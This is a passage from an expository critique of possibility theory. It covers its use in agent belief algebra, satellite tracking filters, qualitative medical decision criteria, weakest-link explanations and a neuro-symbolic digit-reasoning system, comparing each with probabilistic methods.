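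Costa, Souza and Ralha (2026), in *An Algebraic Structuring of Epistemic States for BDI Agents in Uncertain Environments*, start from the weighted beliefs of Bauters and colleagues and combine whole sets of them by adding weights. They prove that the sets then form an abelian group, as the integers do under addition. The order of combination doesn't matter, the empty set changes nothing, and every set has an inverse that cancels it. An agent can therefore withdraw "worn" with weight 3 by adding "worn" with weight −3.

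Inverses also let an agent solve equations about its beliefs. If it believes a claim with weight 10 and wants to find what would make it believe the opposite with weight 20, it can subtract its current beliefs from the target beliefs. Costa and colleagues use this to plan backwards from a goal. In their example, a vacuum-cleaning robot in a world of three squares subtracts the effects of its last action to find the beliefs it must hold before that action.

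Addition makes evidence reversible but gives up the minimum's main advantage, that repeated reports don't count twice. No rule can have both properties. If combining a report with itself changes nothing and the report has an inverse, then combining both sides with that inverse shows that the report is equal to no report at all. So a designer has to choose one property, or keep the reports in a labelled list and recompute the minimum whenever one is withdrawn. Costa and colleagues also have to exclude infinite weights, so their agent can never be absolutely certain of anything.

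Adding weights suits evidence but is a poor model of change in the world. The robot's "clean" action takes 1 from the weight of "dirty" and adds 1 to "not dirty". If three sensor readings have given "dirty" a weight of 3, the robot cleans the floor and still believes by 2 to 1 that it is dirty. The more certain it was that the floor was dirty, the longer it will keep cleaning. The prediction step avoids this because it transfers the possibility of a dirty floor to a clean one, however certain the robot was before.

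### Tracking a satellite with a cloud of points

A satellite's position and velocity are continuous, so a tracker can't list every possible state. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which assumes bell-shaped errors and stores a best estimate and a covariance matrix that describes the size and shape of the uncertainty around it. The unscented Kalman filter handles nonlinear motion by choosing a few points around the estimate and moving each one according to the laws of motion. It then computes a new estimate and covariance from the moved points. With seven quantities to track (three each for position and velocity, and one for drag), it uses 15 points.

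Jah and Haslett (2025), in *The Epistemic Support-Point Filter (ESPF)*, propose a possibilistic alternative. When a sensor detects an object, the object must be somewhere in the sensor's field of view, so they start from a bounded region in which every point is fully possible and outside which nothing is. The version that Jah (2026) describes in *The Epistemic Support-Point Filter* uses graded degrees and a cloud of 106 points:

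1. The filter moves every point according to the laws of motion and widens the cloud to allow for unknown forces.
2. It compares the measurement that each point predicts with the actual one. A point's compatibility is exp(−q/2), where q is the squared mismatch in units of the expected spread.
3. It discards the points with the largest mismatch. A point's earlier degree can't save it.
4. Each survivor gets the minimum of its earlier degree and its compatibility, and the filter rescales the degrees so that the best point has 1.
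5. It fills the cloud up with new points near the survivors. A new point's degree depends on how close it is to them and on their degrees.

Compatibility is a bell curve divided by its peak. This is the relative likelihood that a Kalman filter would use, but combined by minimum instead of product. Jah proves that the discarding rule is optimal among rules that ignore earlier degrees. The proof covers only moments when the cloud is smaller than a reference volume, and the cloud stayed larger throughout both of the paper's two-day runs.

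In *The Geometry of Knowing*, Jah (2026) compares the two filters on a simulated satellite in low orbit. Three ground stations measure its distance and how fast that distance changes, over two days and 877 steps. In the stress run, the satellite makes a 10 m/s manoeuvre after one day and one station's distances are off by 20 m, while the clean run has neither problem. Jah also argues that possibility turns into probability as knowledge becomes complete.

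| | Unscented Kalman filter | Support-point filter |
|---|---|---|
| final position error, both runs | about 1 m | comparable |
| clean run | small covariance after 0.1 day; mismatch score between 0 and 9.4 | width near 0.8; surprisal near 0.1; 13 or 14 points discarded per step |
| stress run | mismatch score jumps near day 1 and is normal again by day 1.2 | necessity up to 1 from about day 0.8; surprisal up to 900; up to 84 points discarded per step |
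| after recovery | covariance as before the manoeuvre | signals still unsettled |

Width is the average gap between possibility and necessity. Necessity nears 1 when one point fits far better than the others, and surprisal grows with the mismatch. Jah concludes that both filters are accurate but only the support-point filter represents its uncertainty faithfully.

The evidence that the Kalman filter is overconfident is weak. Jah notes that its mismatch score regularly exceeds 5.99 in the clean run, but a perfectly calibrated filter would exceed that limit 5% of the time, or about 44 times in 877 measurements. It would also exceed 9.4 about eight times, so if the Kalman filter's scores never did, it was, if anything, too cautious. The Kalman filter's variances add up to about 10⁻⁵ km², which allows a position uncertainty of up to 3 m. That is reasonable for an error of 1 m.

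The support-point filter's width stays near 0.8 when nothing is wrong. Under Jah's rule, probability is appropriate only when the width is below 0.5, which would have ruled out the Kalman filter on a run that it handled well. The width is also relative to the size of the region under consideration, so a cloud of a few metres and one of many kilometres can have the same value, whereas the covariance gives the uncertainty in metres.

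The early warning is also doubtful. No filter can detect a manoeuvre before it happens, so a signal at day 0.8 must have another cause. In the paper on the filter itself, the station's fault is present from the start, which could explain the signal. *The Geometry of Knowing* dates that fault to around day 1, which would make the signal a false alarm. Both papers report surprisal peaks of about 640 and 900, as if they described the same run, but their stated process noise (the allowance for unknown forces) differs by a factor of 14, so the two filters may not have run under the same settings.

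Surprisal is much the same quantity as the Kalman filter's mismatch score. Jah's formula for the combined surprisal can't exceed 1, so peaks in the hundreds must be the raw mismatches. The Kalman score also jumped when the satellite manoeuvred, and logging it gives a permanent record of the event. Jah's own scheme for switching between the filters uses that score to determine when the Kalman filter has become unreliable. The test used a Kalman filter with standard settings, whereas engineers who expect manoeuvres raise the process noise when the score jumps, or run several models of the motion side by side. A single scenario also can't show how often either filter raises a false alarm, or how often the true orbit lies inside its region of possible orbits.

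Jah has a point about people who receive only the estimate and the covariance. A basic Kalman filter's covariance hardly responds to how badly its predictions miss, so around day 1 it could have stayed at a few metres while the error reached kilometres. Anyone using that covariance to predict a collision would have been badly misled. Sending them the mismatch score too would have warned them, without replacing the filter.

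## Can an action be chosen from ordinal degrees?

When the doctor assumed nothing about how common the disease was, the min-based network assigned a possibility of 1 to "disease" and 0.3 to "no disease" after a fever and a positive test. She now has to decide whether to treat the patient or wait, and she would like to do so without turning these degrees into probabilities.

### Treat, dismiss or test again

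The simplest rule uses the disease's N and Π directly. She treats if N is high, rules the disease out if Π is low, and looks for more information if N is low and Π is high. Suppose she treats at N = 0.6 or above and rules the disease out at Π = 0.4 or below. At the start, Π = 1 and N = 0, so she examines the patient. The fever raises N to 0.4, so she orders the test. The positive result raises N to 0.7, so she treats.

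A doctor who works with a single probability usually has one cut-off for treatment, set by the utilities of the outcomes. Suppose treating has utility 0.8 if the patient has the disease and 0.5 if not, while waiting has utility 0 if the patient has it and 1 if not. If the probability of disease is p, the expected utility of treating is 0.8p + 0.5(1 − p) and that of waiting is 1 − p, so treating is better when p exceeds about 0.38. This comparison doesn't include the option of finding out more, and a p of 0.5 leads to treatment whether it comes from a large study or a guess.

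She could add a middle band, treating above 0.6, say, and dismissing below 0.2. The possibilistic rule works in a similar way. Since either N is 0 or Π is 1, every pair falls on a single scale from "certainly not" through ignorance to "certainly", and the rule sets two cut-offs on that scale. It adds a midpoint that means ignorance. But the well-tested coin also falls at that midpoint, so a wide gap between N and Π can also lead someone to look for information that doesn't exist. Nothing so far explains why the cut-offs should be 0.6 and 0.4.

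### A pessimistic and an optimistic value

Two criteria derive the cut-offs from the outcomes. The pessimistic value of an action is

min over states s of max(1 − π(s), u(s)),

where u(s) is the utility of the action's outcome in state s. A bad outcome counts only as far as its state is possible. A state with possibility 0.3 can't pull the value below 0.7, however terrible the outcome. The optimistic value is

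max over states s of min(π(s), u(s)),

so a good outcome counts only as far as its state is possible.

| | Disease (π = 1) | No disease (π = 0.3) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| treat, pessimistic | max(0, 0.8) = 0.8 | max(0.7, 0.5) = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| wait, pessimistic | max(0, 0) = 0 | max(0.7, 1) = 1 | 0 |
| treat, optimistic | min(1, 0.8) = 0.8 | min(0.3, 0.5) = 0.3 | 0.8 |
| wait, optimistic | min(1, 0) = 0 | min(0.3, 1) = 0.3 | 0.3 |

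Treating is the better choice under both criteria. The pessimistic criterion generalizes the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of judging each decision by its worst consequence. Dubois and Prade's *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory* recovers Wald's rule when the decision-maker knows nothing and softens it when some states are more plausible than others.

The two criteria can disagree when the doctor knows less. Under total ignorance, the pessimistic values are 0.5 for treating and 0 for waiting, and the optimistic values are 0.8 and 1. A pessimist treats unless N(no disease) reaches 0.5, and an optimist treats only if N(disease) exceeds 0.2. Between these thresholds their choices conflict, and that is a better reason to look for more information than an arbitrary pair of cut-offs. After the fever alone, both would treat, whereas under the rule with cut-offs of 0.6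 and 0.4 the doctor ordered another test.

One can also compute the pessimistic value with ordinary logic. Dubois and Prade give each goal a priority, just as possibilistic logic gives each belief a certainty. The doctor believes "disease" to degree 0.7. Her goals are that sick patients get treatment (priority 1), that healthy ones don't (0.5), and that nobody does (0.2, because the treatment is unpleasant even when it works). The utility of an outcome is 1 minus the priority of the most important goal it breaks, which reproduces the four utilities above. An action reaches the value α if the action and the beliefs with certainty at least α together imply that every goal with priority above 1 − α is met. Treatment reaches 0.7, because at that level she can rely on "disease" and only has to meet the goals with priorities 1 and 0.5. At 0.8 she can no longer rely on "disease", so she can't rule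 out that she is treating a healthy patient. The value of treatment is therefore 0.7.

### What the axioms require

Savage's axioms concern a person's ranking of acts, where an act is anything that assigns an outcome to each state. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, a paper from 1998, state axioms of the same kind for the ordinal criteria. They keep some of Savage's demands. The person must be able to rank all acts, she must prefer some outcome to another, and improving an act's outcome in some states must never make the act worse. They give up the sure-thing principle, which possibility rankings violate, and put two conditions in its place:

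- If she prefers act g to act f, and also prefers some fixed outcome to f, then she still prefers g to f after someone caps all of g's outcomes at the fixed one.
- If she prefers f to g, and also prefers f to some fixed outcome, then she still prefers f to g after someone raises g's worse outcomes to the fixed one.

Both conditions sound harmless, but anyone who ranks acts by their average payoff breaks them. Dubois and colleagues give a numerical example for the cap. Act g pays 1,000 with probability 0.93 and 2 otherwise. Act f pays 3 with probability 0.93 and 100 otherwise, which averages 9.79. Both g and a sure 10 are better than f. But capping g at 10 lowers its average to 9.44, which makes f the better act.

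The answer that seems right depends on how often one expects to make the choice. Over a thousand rounds, f yields more. Someone who chooses once and treats a 93% chance as good enough to count on expects 10 from the capped act and 3 from f. The framework is intended for one-time choices like this, in which the person settles on states she finds plausible and evaluates the act in those states.

Together the axioms imply that the value of an act with two possible outcomes is the median of the better utility, the worse utility and the decision maker's confidence in the event that leads to the better outcome. Their example is a driver who picks a route to a meeting. If she is confident enough that there is no traffic jam, she values the route as if the delay will be small, and if she has no confidence in that, she values it as if she will be stuck. If her confidence lies between the two utilities,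 the value of the route equals her confidence. For treatment, the median of 0.8, 0.5 and N(disease) = 0.7 is 0.7, as in the table, and replacing N by Π = 1 gives the optimistic 0.8.

So far, the confidence could be any measure that never falls when an event gets wider, including a probability. One more axiom narrows it to necessity. Under this axiom, if changing an act's outcomes in some states makes it strictly better, then making the corresponding change only in the remaining states does not. For example, waiting has a pessimistic value of 0 because of its outcome for a patient with the disease, so a change that helps such patients raises the value, while a change that helps only healthy ones does not. The mirror-image axiom, about changes that make an act worse, gives possibility and the optimistic criterion.

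*Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* presents such axioms as an "operationally testable description" of the theory, because one can watch a person's choices and check whether they obey the axioms. The axioms show what a person who uses the criteria has accepted, but they do little to persuade someone who thinks that help for healthy patients should count too.

### One scale for certainty and for worth

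The median puts a degree of certainty, 0.7, between two utilities, 0.8 and 0.5. That makes sense only if the doctor can compare certainty with how good an outcome is. Suppose there is also a mild remedy, with utility 0.6 whether or not the patient has the disease. The pessimist prefers full treatment, which has a value of 0.7. If the doctor relabels the possibility of "no disease" from 0.3 to 0.6, the ranking of the states is unchanged, but the certainty of disease falls to 0.4, the value of full treatment falls to 0.5, and the pessimist now prefers the mild remedy.

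So the degrees are ordinal only in a restricted sense. She can relabel the whole scale, certainties and utilities together, but not one without the other. She can set how certainties correspond to utilities by comparing gambles with sure outcomes. N(disease) = 0.7 means that a pessimist is indifferent between a sure outcome worth 0.7 and a gamble that gives the best outcome if the patient has the disease and the worst if not. Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes*, propose asking experts for utilities and possibilities jointly through such comparisons.

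Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin call the shared scale a strong assumption and point out that classical utility theory also makes it. The axioms introduce it implicitly at the start, because ranking all acts includes ranking every gamble against every sure outcome. This is a demanding requirement for an expert who chose the ordinal theory because all she could do was put three causes in order.

### Ties between unequal actions

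Suppose the hospital stocks a second drug that works just as well on the disease but kills healthy patients. Its utilities are 0.8 and 0, compared with 0.8 and 0.5 for the usual drug. Its pessimistic value is the smaller of 0.8 and max(0.7, 0), which is 0.7, the same as for the usual drug. Both drugs have an optimistic value of 0.8. The two criteria therefore rank the drugs equally, although the second is never better and is much worse if the patient is healthy, which the doctor considers possible.

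Two actions with the same bad worst case can also get the same pessimistic value, even if one is otherwise better. Waiting at home and waiting on a crowded ward are both worth 0 if the patient has the disease. If he doesn't, waiting at home is worth 1 and waiting on the ward is worth 0.4, because he may catch something there. The pessimistic value is 0 for both.

An expected-utility maximizer who gives every state positive probability never ranks these pairs equal. This failure of "efficiency" is the drowning effect applied to outcomes instead of beliefs, and Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, describe it as general among qualitative models.

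Small chances do not add up in possibility theory, as with the ten obscure fuel faults. Suppose the patient is probably healthy, but any of twenty rare conditions would make waiting a disaster, with utility 0. The doctor gives each condition a possibility of 0.2. The pessimistic value of waiting is 0.8, the same as with only one such condition, so she prefers waiting to a precautionary treatment with a certain utility of 0.7. If each condition instead has a probability of 2%, the expected utility of waiting is 0.98 with one condition but 0.6 with twenty, so with twenty she should treat. She could fix this by giving the whole group a higher possibility, but she would have to add up the twenty chances to know that it should be higher.

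### Comparing actions state by state

One way to avoid the shared scale is to compare two actions only by which does better in each state. In the 1999 paper *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, Fargier (2013) makes this restriction an axiom and finds that only one form of rule satisfies it. Under that rule, one action is better than another if the event in which it does better is more plausible than the event in which it does worse.

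If plausibility means probability, this rule can produce a cycle of preferences, as majority voting can. Suppose three diseases are equally probable. From best to worst, the drugs rank A, B, C for the first disease, B, C, A for the second, and C, A, B for the third. Then A is better than B for two of the three diseases, B is better than C for two, and C is better than A for two.

In *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, Dubois, Fargier and Perny show that preventing such circles by requiring strict preference to be transitive restricts the plausibility ranking to the kind that governs rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly". The ranking then shares one of the main properties of possibility theory. If unanimity and anonymity are also required, only a necessity measure can encode it. In such a ranking, a more plausible state outweighs any number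 of less plausible ones.

This result supports possibility theory, which follows from simply requiring that choice be ordinal, but the resulting rule can make poor choices. If the states all have different ranks, the most plausible state in which two actions differ decides between them. Suppose "no disease" has possibility 1 and "disease" 0.9. Waiting is better in the more plausible state, so the doctor waits, even if the untreated disease is fatal and the drug has only mild side effects. If possibility and utility shared a scale, the pessimistic criterion would favor treatment, by 0.5 to 0.1. If the two states tie, the ordinal rule gives no verdict.

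In *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, Dubois and Fargier, who developed these methods, write that the ordinal approaches are often indecisive because they can't compare many actions, too adventurous because they consider only the most plausible states, or too coarse because the value scale has few levels. Dropping the shared scale causes the first two faults, and keeping it causes the third.

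### Breaking ties leads back to expected utility

The coarse criteria are easier to repair, using the leximin ordering, the list comparison that separated the worn machine from the broken one. For the pessimistic criterion, each state contributes a pair of numbers, 1 − π and u, and the criterion keeps only the larger. The refined version sorts the states from worst to best and compares the larger numbers first, using the smaller ones to break ties. For "no disease", the usual drug has the pair 0.7 and 0.5, and the lethal one has 0.7 and 0. These are the worst pairs for both drugs, and 0.5 is better than 0, so the usual drug ranks higher.

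The doctor might instead try to break ties by multiplying the degrees, as the product-based version of the theory does, but this can reverse cases the minimum decided. For example, the minimum ranks degrees of 0.5 and 0.5 above degrees of 0.4 and 1, but the products, 0.25 and 0.4, reverse the order. Ben Amor, Dubois and colleagues show in *Preference Modeling with Possibilistic Networks* that leximin, unlike the product, respects every strict preference of the minimum.

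In a decision with several stages, a sequence of events is only as possible as its least possible step, so if the first step has possibility 0.4, later differences above 0.4 are lost before outcomes are compared. Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, in *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, give an example in which two plans tie for this reason even after the refinement, although one makes the better choice at the second stage. They therefore compare the complete lists of steps instead of one summary degree per sequence. Their method never rates a plan equal to one that improves on it at some stage, and runs in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree.

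What Fargier and Sabbadin found is that this kind of repair turns the criteria back into expected utility, with numbers spaced so far apart that only their order matters. The doctor's case shows how. Convert each level to a weight:

| Level | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 0 |

The weights of the possibilities can serve as probabilities (after a tiny rescaling, since they sum to 1.001), and the weights of 1 − u as losses. The usual drug has an expected loss of about 0.0000001 from patients with the disease and 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 from healthy ones. The lethal drug has the same loss from patients with the disease and 0.001 from healthy ones. Waiting has an expected loss of about 1. Minimizing expected loss ranks the usual drug first, the lethal one second and waiting last, as the refined pessimistic criterion does.

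So a doctor who starts from an ordinal scale and refuses to be indifferent between the two drugs ends up choosing like someone who maximizes expected utility. This supports expected utility, and it also justifies the refined criteria, which share its good properties but require only comparisons from her. But she chooses as if the chance that the patient is healthy were about one in a thousand, when she may have meant 0.3 as a serious doubt. These are the big-stepped probabilities of the order-of-magnitude reading, so the limits of that reading apply here too.

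The refinement also does not make small chances add up. It only breaks ties, so it keeps every strict preference of the original criterion, and the doctor considering the twenty rare conditions still chooses to wait.

### What is a further test worth?

With a perfect test, the doctor would treat the patients who have the disease (0.8) and send the healthy ones home (1). Without it, she treats everyone. The test changes what she does only for healthy patients, who gain 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each. If q is the probability that a patient like this is healthy, the average gain is 0.5q, which is 0.125 at q = 0.25 and 0.025 at q = 0.05. If the pain and delay of the test lower each patient's utility by 0.05, the test is worthwhile only when q is above 0.1.

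She has to know how often the result would change her decision and how much she would gain when it does, multiply the two, and subtract the cost. These steps need magnitudes, because products and differences have no meaning on an ordinal scale.

She can partly account for the burden of testing by including it in the outcomes. If she grades "tested, then treated for the disease" at 0.75 and "tested, then sent home healthy" at 0.95, the pessimistic value of testing is 0.75, against 0.7 for treating at once, so she orders the test. She would do so for any possibility of "no disease" above 0.25, regardless of how many patients bear the burden of testing for the benefit of a few. A possibility of 0.3, read as an upper bound, is compatible with q = 0.05, where testing loses 0.025 per patient, and with q = 0.25, where it gains 0.075.

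The optimistic criterion does worse. An optimist assumes that the favourable state will turn up, so even a free and perfect test adds nothing. The best outcome in each state, capped by the possibility of that state, already determines the value of the best single action. The doctor gets 0.8 by treating at once and the same by testing first.

Drougard and colleagues faced both problems in their rover planner. The planner is optimistic about the results of its actions, but it counts a final belief as good only to the extent that the rover is certain of being in a good state, so checking the rocks can be worthwhile. The counting variable penalizes the checks, because a higher count lowers the grade of the outcome. Each further kind of penalty would need another such variable and a grade for every combination of values.

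The doctor can say more if the degrees are numerical and bound a probability. If q is at most 0.3, the perfect test is worth between 0 and 0.15, so she should refuse it if it costs 0.2. If it costs 0.05, the bounds don't determine whether she should use it, and she needs a better estimate of how many patients like this one are healthy.

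## Are the conclusions easier to explain?

Anyone who acts on a degree of certainty may have to justify it, as when a patient asks why a doctor is so sure. Supporters of possibility theory argue that it makes this easier. A result computed with minimum and maximum always equals one of the input numbers, or 1 minus one of them, so the doctor can point to the input that determined the result.

### The weakest link

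Suppose a program that monitors a machine holds three statements:

| Statement | Certainty |
|---|---|
| the vibration reading is high | 0.9 |
| a high reading means that a bearing is worn | 0.6 |
| a worn bearing makes the machine overheat | 0.8 |

In possibilistic logic, a conclusion is as certain as the least certain statement in its proof, so "the machine will overheat" has certainty 0.6. Dubois and Prade trace this idea back to the ancient Greek philosopher Theophrastus. An operator can be told in one sentence that the certainty is only 0.6 because a high reading doesn't always mean a worn bearing. The other two certainties could lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1 without changing the result. The operator also learns what to improve, since better evidence that vibration indicates wear could raise the conclusion's certainty to 0.8, but a better sensor would not raise it.

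A claim can also have more than one proof. *The PITA System* (2011), a paper on logic programming, handles such cases by taking the minimum degree within each proof and the maximum over the proofs. If an inspector is certain to degree 0.7 that the bearing is worn, the inspector's report and the overheating rule prove the conclusion to degree 0.7. The explanation then no longer needs the vibration reading.

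In a probability calculation, every input affects the result. Suppose the reading is high with probability 0.9, a bearing is worn with probability 0.6 if the reading is high and 0.1 if it isn't, and the machine overheats with probability 0.8 if a bearing is worn and 0.2 if not. The probability of a worn bearing is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the probability of overheating is 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.53. Changing any of the five starting numbers changes the 0.53, so no single one explains it.

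Only the min-based version has this advantage. In the product-based disease network, the necessity of the disease after a fever and a positive test was 1 − (0.6 × 0.3)/0.4 = 0.55, which depends on three of the doctor's entries.

### Asking why not

People often want to know why a system did not reach some other conclusion. Farreny and Prade (2013), in *Positive and negative explanations of uncertain reasoning*, a paper from 1989, answer such questions by solving the min-max equations backwards. Their example is a program that recommends professions from three rules of thumb:

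- People who like meeting others should become professors, business people, lawyers or doctors.
- People who are fond of inventing things should become engineers, researchers or architects, and people who aren't should avoid these jobs.
- People who want job security and enjoy intellectual speculation should become professors or researchers.

For a man called Peter, "professor" gets possibility 1, "lawyer" 0.6 and "researcher" 0.2. The 0.6 comes solely from the certainty, to degree 0.4, that Peter wants security and enjoys speculation, which counts against becoming a lawyer.

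Suppose Peter asks what would raise "researcher" to 0.8. According to the equations, it must be possible to degree 0.8 or more both that he is fond of inventing and that he doesn't like meeting people. These conditions come from different rules, so Peter could not have found them by reading one rule. They also show that the first rule keeps sociable people out of research. That is questionable advice, and seeing it could lead someone to correct the rule.

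Farreny and Prade also suggest concentrating on results that would surprise the user. They measure surprise as 1 minus the highest degree to which any value fits both the conclusion and what the user believes. If Peter was sure that the program would recommend research, his surprise is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. They think explanations should usually cover one layer of rules at a time, because longer ones are hard to follow.

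### What the single number leaves out

In the min-based disease network, N(disease) was 0.7 after a fever and a positive test. The weakest-link explanation is that a positive test in a healthy patient has possibility only 0.3. But if the doctor had given the disease a prior possibility of 0.2 instead of 0.4, with the same test table, the disease would have degree 0.2 and its absence 0.3 before rescaling, and she would conclude with necessity 0.8 that the patient is healthy. The 0.3 explains the value 0.7, but the conclusion also depends on the prior of 0.4 being higher than 0.3. A fuller explanation would add how far each of the other degrees could move before the answer changed.

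A proof with one weak premise also gets the same certainty as a proof with many equally weak ones. A conclusion that rests on ten statements with certainty 0.6 has certainty 0.6, and it would still have 0.6 if nine of them were beyond doubt. If the ten were independent claims with probability 0.6 each, the probability that all of them hold would be about 0.006. The list comparison that separated the worn machine from the broken one would also distinguish these two proofs, but the explanation would then involve every premise instead of a single link.

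Ties cause a more practical problem. If the rules about vibration and overheating both had certainty 0.6, improving only one would not make the conclusion more certain. A program that named only one would send the operator to do useless work, so it has to name both.

Nor is it a defect of probability that every input contributes, because one can often say how much. In the Bayesian version of the disease network, the prior odds were 0.4 to 1. The fever multiplied them by 5/3 and the positive test by 10/3, which gave a probability of 0.69. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

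| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| prior odds | −1.32 |
| fever | +0.74 |
| positive test | +1.74 |
| total | +1.15 |

A patient can see that the test mattered more than twice as much as the fever and that the disease was unlikely to begin with. The min-based explanation leaves out the fever. The sums are this simple only when the clues are independent given the disease. In a network with many connections, the contributions overlap. Researchers were already working on explaining probabilistic conclusions by 1989, when Farreny and Prade mentioned PATHFINDER, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, as an earlier attempt.

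### Keeping track of the reasons

Another way to show more than one number is to leave the certainties as letters. Let *v* be the certainty of the vibration reading, *w* that of the rule about wear, *h* that of the rule about overheating and *i* that of the inspector's report. The certainty that the machine will overheat is then

max(min(v, w, h), min(i, h)) = min(h, max(min(v, w), i)).

The right-hand side shows that both proofs need *h*, which the number 0.7 did not show. The operator doesn't need exact levels either. If she knows only that *w* is below *i* and *i* is below *h*, the certainty is *i*, whatever the sensor's level. Dubois and Prade describe two methods for calculating certainty when the order of the levels is only partly known. One labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that would support it, so it also records why someone holds the claim.

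Their logic of reasons attaches a statement to each claim instead of a certainty level. The pair (the bearing is worn, the reading is high) means that a high reading is a reason to believe the bearing is worn. This is weaker than "if the reading is high, the bearing is worn", so the operator can accept the pair and still allow that a sound bearing could give a high reading. She can also hold reasons for and against the same claim.

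Reasons combine much as the labels for groups of agents do. Suppose the machine's age is a reason to believe that a worn bearing would make it overheat. Then "the reading is high and the machine is old" is a reason to believe that it will overheat. If a smell of burning is another reason, then "the reading is high and the machine is old, or there is a smell of burning" is also a reason. If both a high reading and the lack of one are reasons for the same claim, the claim holds outright, which we couldn't conclude from certainty levels.

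Negation can apply to the claim, to the reason or to the whole pair. The operator can therefore distinguish "a high reading is a reason to think that the bearing is sound", "a normal reading is a reason to think that it is worn" and "a high reading is no reason to think that it is worn". A single degree would not distinguish them. However, labels grow with the number of proofs, and a long enough label is no easier to read than the program's log.

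### Reading digits and reasoning about them

*П-NeSy* (Baaj and Marquis, 2025) combines a neural network with possibilistic rules. Its simplest task is to decide whether two images, each of a handwritten 0 or 1, show the same digit.

1. The network gives each image a probability for each digit.
2. A program converts the probabilities into degrees of possibility, by the reversed betting rule in one version and by tail sums in the other. In one example, the first image is a 0 to degree 1 and a 1 to degree 0.01, and the second is a 1 to degree 1 and a 0 to degree 0.04.
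3. Rules connect the digits to pairs. One rule is "if the first image is a 0, the pair is (0, 0) or (0, 1)".
4. Each pair gets the lowest degree that any rule allows it. Here (0, 1) gets 1, (0, 0) gets 0.04 and the other two pairs get 0.01.
5. A second set of rules sorts the pairs into "same" and "different". "Different" gets 1 and "same" gets 0.04.

Each rule "if p then q" has two parameters, r and s. The rule is certain to degree 1 − r, and the rule "if not p then not q" is certain to degree 1 − s. The possibility of q is the larger of π(p) and s, and the possibility of "not q" is the larger of π(not p) and r. For example, with r = 0.5 and s = 0.3, "not q" is possible to degree 0.5 when p is certain, and q is possible to degree 0.3 when p is impossible. In the digit task both parameters are 0.

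The program applies all the rules in a set with one min-max matrix product, which works like ordinary matrix multiplication but takes the larger of two numbers instead of multiplying them, and the smallest of the results instead of adding them. It therefore needs an amount of computation comparable to that of an ordinary matrix product, while probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog must solve the harder counting problems of probabilistic inference.

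Baaj and Marquis tested the system on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the addition task, the system receives two numbers as rows of images and must give every digit of their sum. Its rules add one column at a time and carry the 1. In the Sudoku task, it must decide whether a completed grid of images breaks the puzzle's rules. Except for the plain network, the other systems in the table also combine neural networks with logic. The table's figures are average percentages of correct answers over ten runs.

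| System | 1 digit | 2 | 4 | 15 | 100 | Sudoku 4×4 | Sudoku 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | 80.5 | 77.5 | timeout | – | – | – | – |
| NeuPSL | 97.3 | 93.9 | timeout | – | – | 89.7 | 51.5 |
| DeepProbLog | 97.2 | 95.2 | timeout | – | – | – | – |
| NeurASP | 97.3 | 93.9 | timeout | – | – | – | – |
| DeepStochLog | 97.9 | 96.4 | 92.7 | timeout | – | – | – |
| Embed2Sym | 97.6 | 93.8 | 91.7 | 60.5 | timeout | – | – |
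| A-NeSI | 97.7 | 96.0 | 92.6 | 75.9 | overflow | 89.8 | 62.3 |
| DeepSoftLog | 98.4 | 96.6 | 93.5 | 77.1 | 25.6 | 94.2 | 65.0 |
| plain neural network | – | – | – | – | – | 51.5 | 51.2 |
| Π-NeSy, reversed betting rule | 99.0 | 97.9 | 96.2 | 86.6 | 34.2 | 96.8 | 73.3 |
| Π-NeSy, tail sums | 98.9 | 98.0 | 95.9 | 87.1 | 35.8 | 96.1 | 74.1 |

Π-NeSy leads in every comparison because of its neural network. Baaj and Marquis got identical results when they set all the rule parameters to 0 instead of learning them. With the parameters at 0, the rules are certain, so the answer with possibility degree 1 is the one that follows from the most probable digit in each image. Adding those digits in the ordinary way would give the same sums.

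The accuracies support this. The network reads about 99.5% of digits correctly, so it reads all 30 digits in a sum of two 15-digit numbers correctly about 87% of the time, which matches the whole system's accuracy on these sums. With 2,500 training images instead of 50,000, the system's accuracy on these sums fell to about 40%.

The comparison is also uneven because Π-NeSy's network learned from images that people had labelled with the correct digits, whereas DeepProbLog, for example, learns to read digits from the sums alone, which is much harder. Baaj and Marquis also ran their rules on a network with DeepSoftLog's design and still beat DeepSoftLog, by 82.0% to 77.1% on 15-digit sums, but they again trained the network on labelled digits, so the difference in training remained.

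On a MacBook Air, Π-NeSy took 0.002 seconds to answer a one-digit sum and 0.18 seconds for a 100-digit one. A 4×4 Sudoku took 0.03 seconds and a 9×9 one 0.6 to 0.7. Learning took 20 to 31 minutes for addition, under three minutes for the small Sudoku and almost two and a half hours for the large one. Baaj and Marquis give no times for the other systems apart from the timeouts, so the only clear speed advantage is that Π-NeSy finished sums on which several others timed out.

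The system can produce two kinds of explanation. A justification lists the facts that suffice for a result. In the example above, "same" gets only 0.04 because that is the possibility that the second image is a 0. An "even if" explanation lists facts that would not have changed the result. But the justification goes back only as far as the digits. It doesn't explain why the network gave the second image a 0.04 possibility of being a 0, which is as obscure as in any other neural network.

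Baaj and Marquis illustrate the justifications with one pair of images and do not test them on people. A useful test would show two groups the same conclusions, one with weakest-link explanations and the other with lists of contributions, and compare how well each group predicts the system's mistakes.

### Do people judge uncertainty this way?

If people already reason by the weakest link, they should find such explanations natural. Psychologists had long known that human judgements of uncertainty often break the rules of probability. In *Testing the descriptive validity of possibility theory in human judgments of uncertainty*, Raufaste, da Silva Neves and Mariné (2003) ran four experiments to see whether possibility theory describes these judgements better. They concluded that human judgement is essentially qualitative and closer to possibility theory than to probability.

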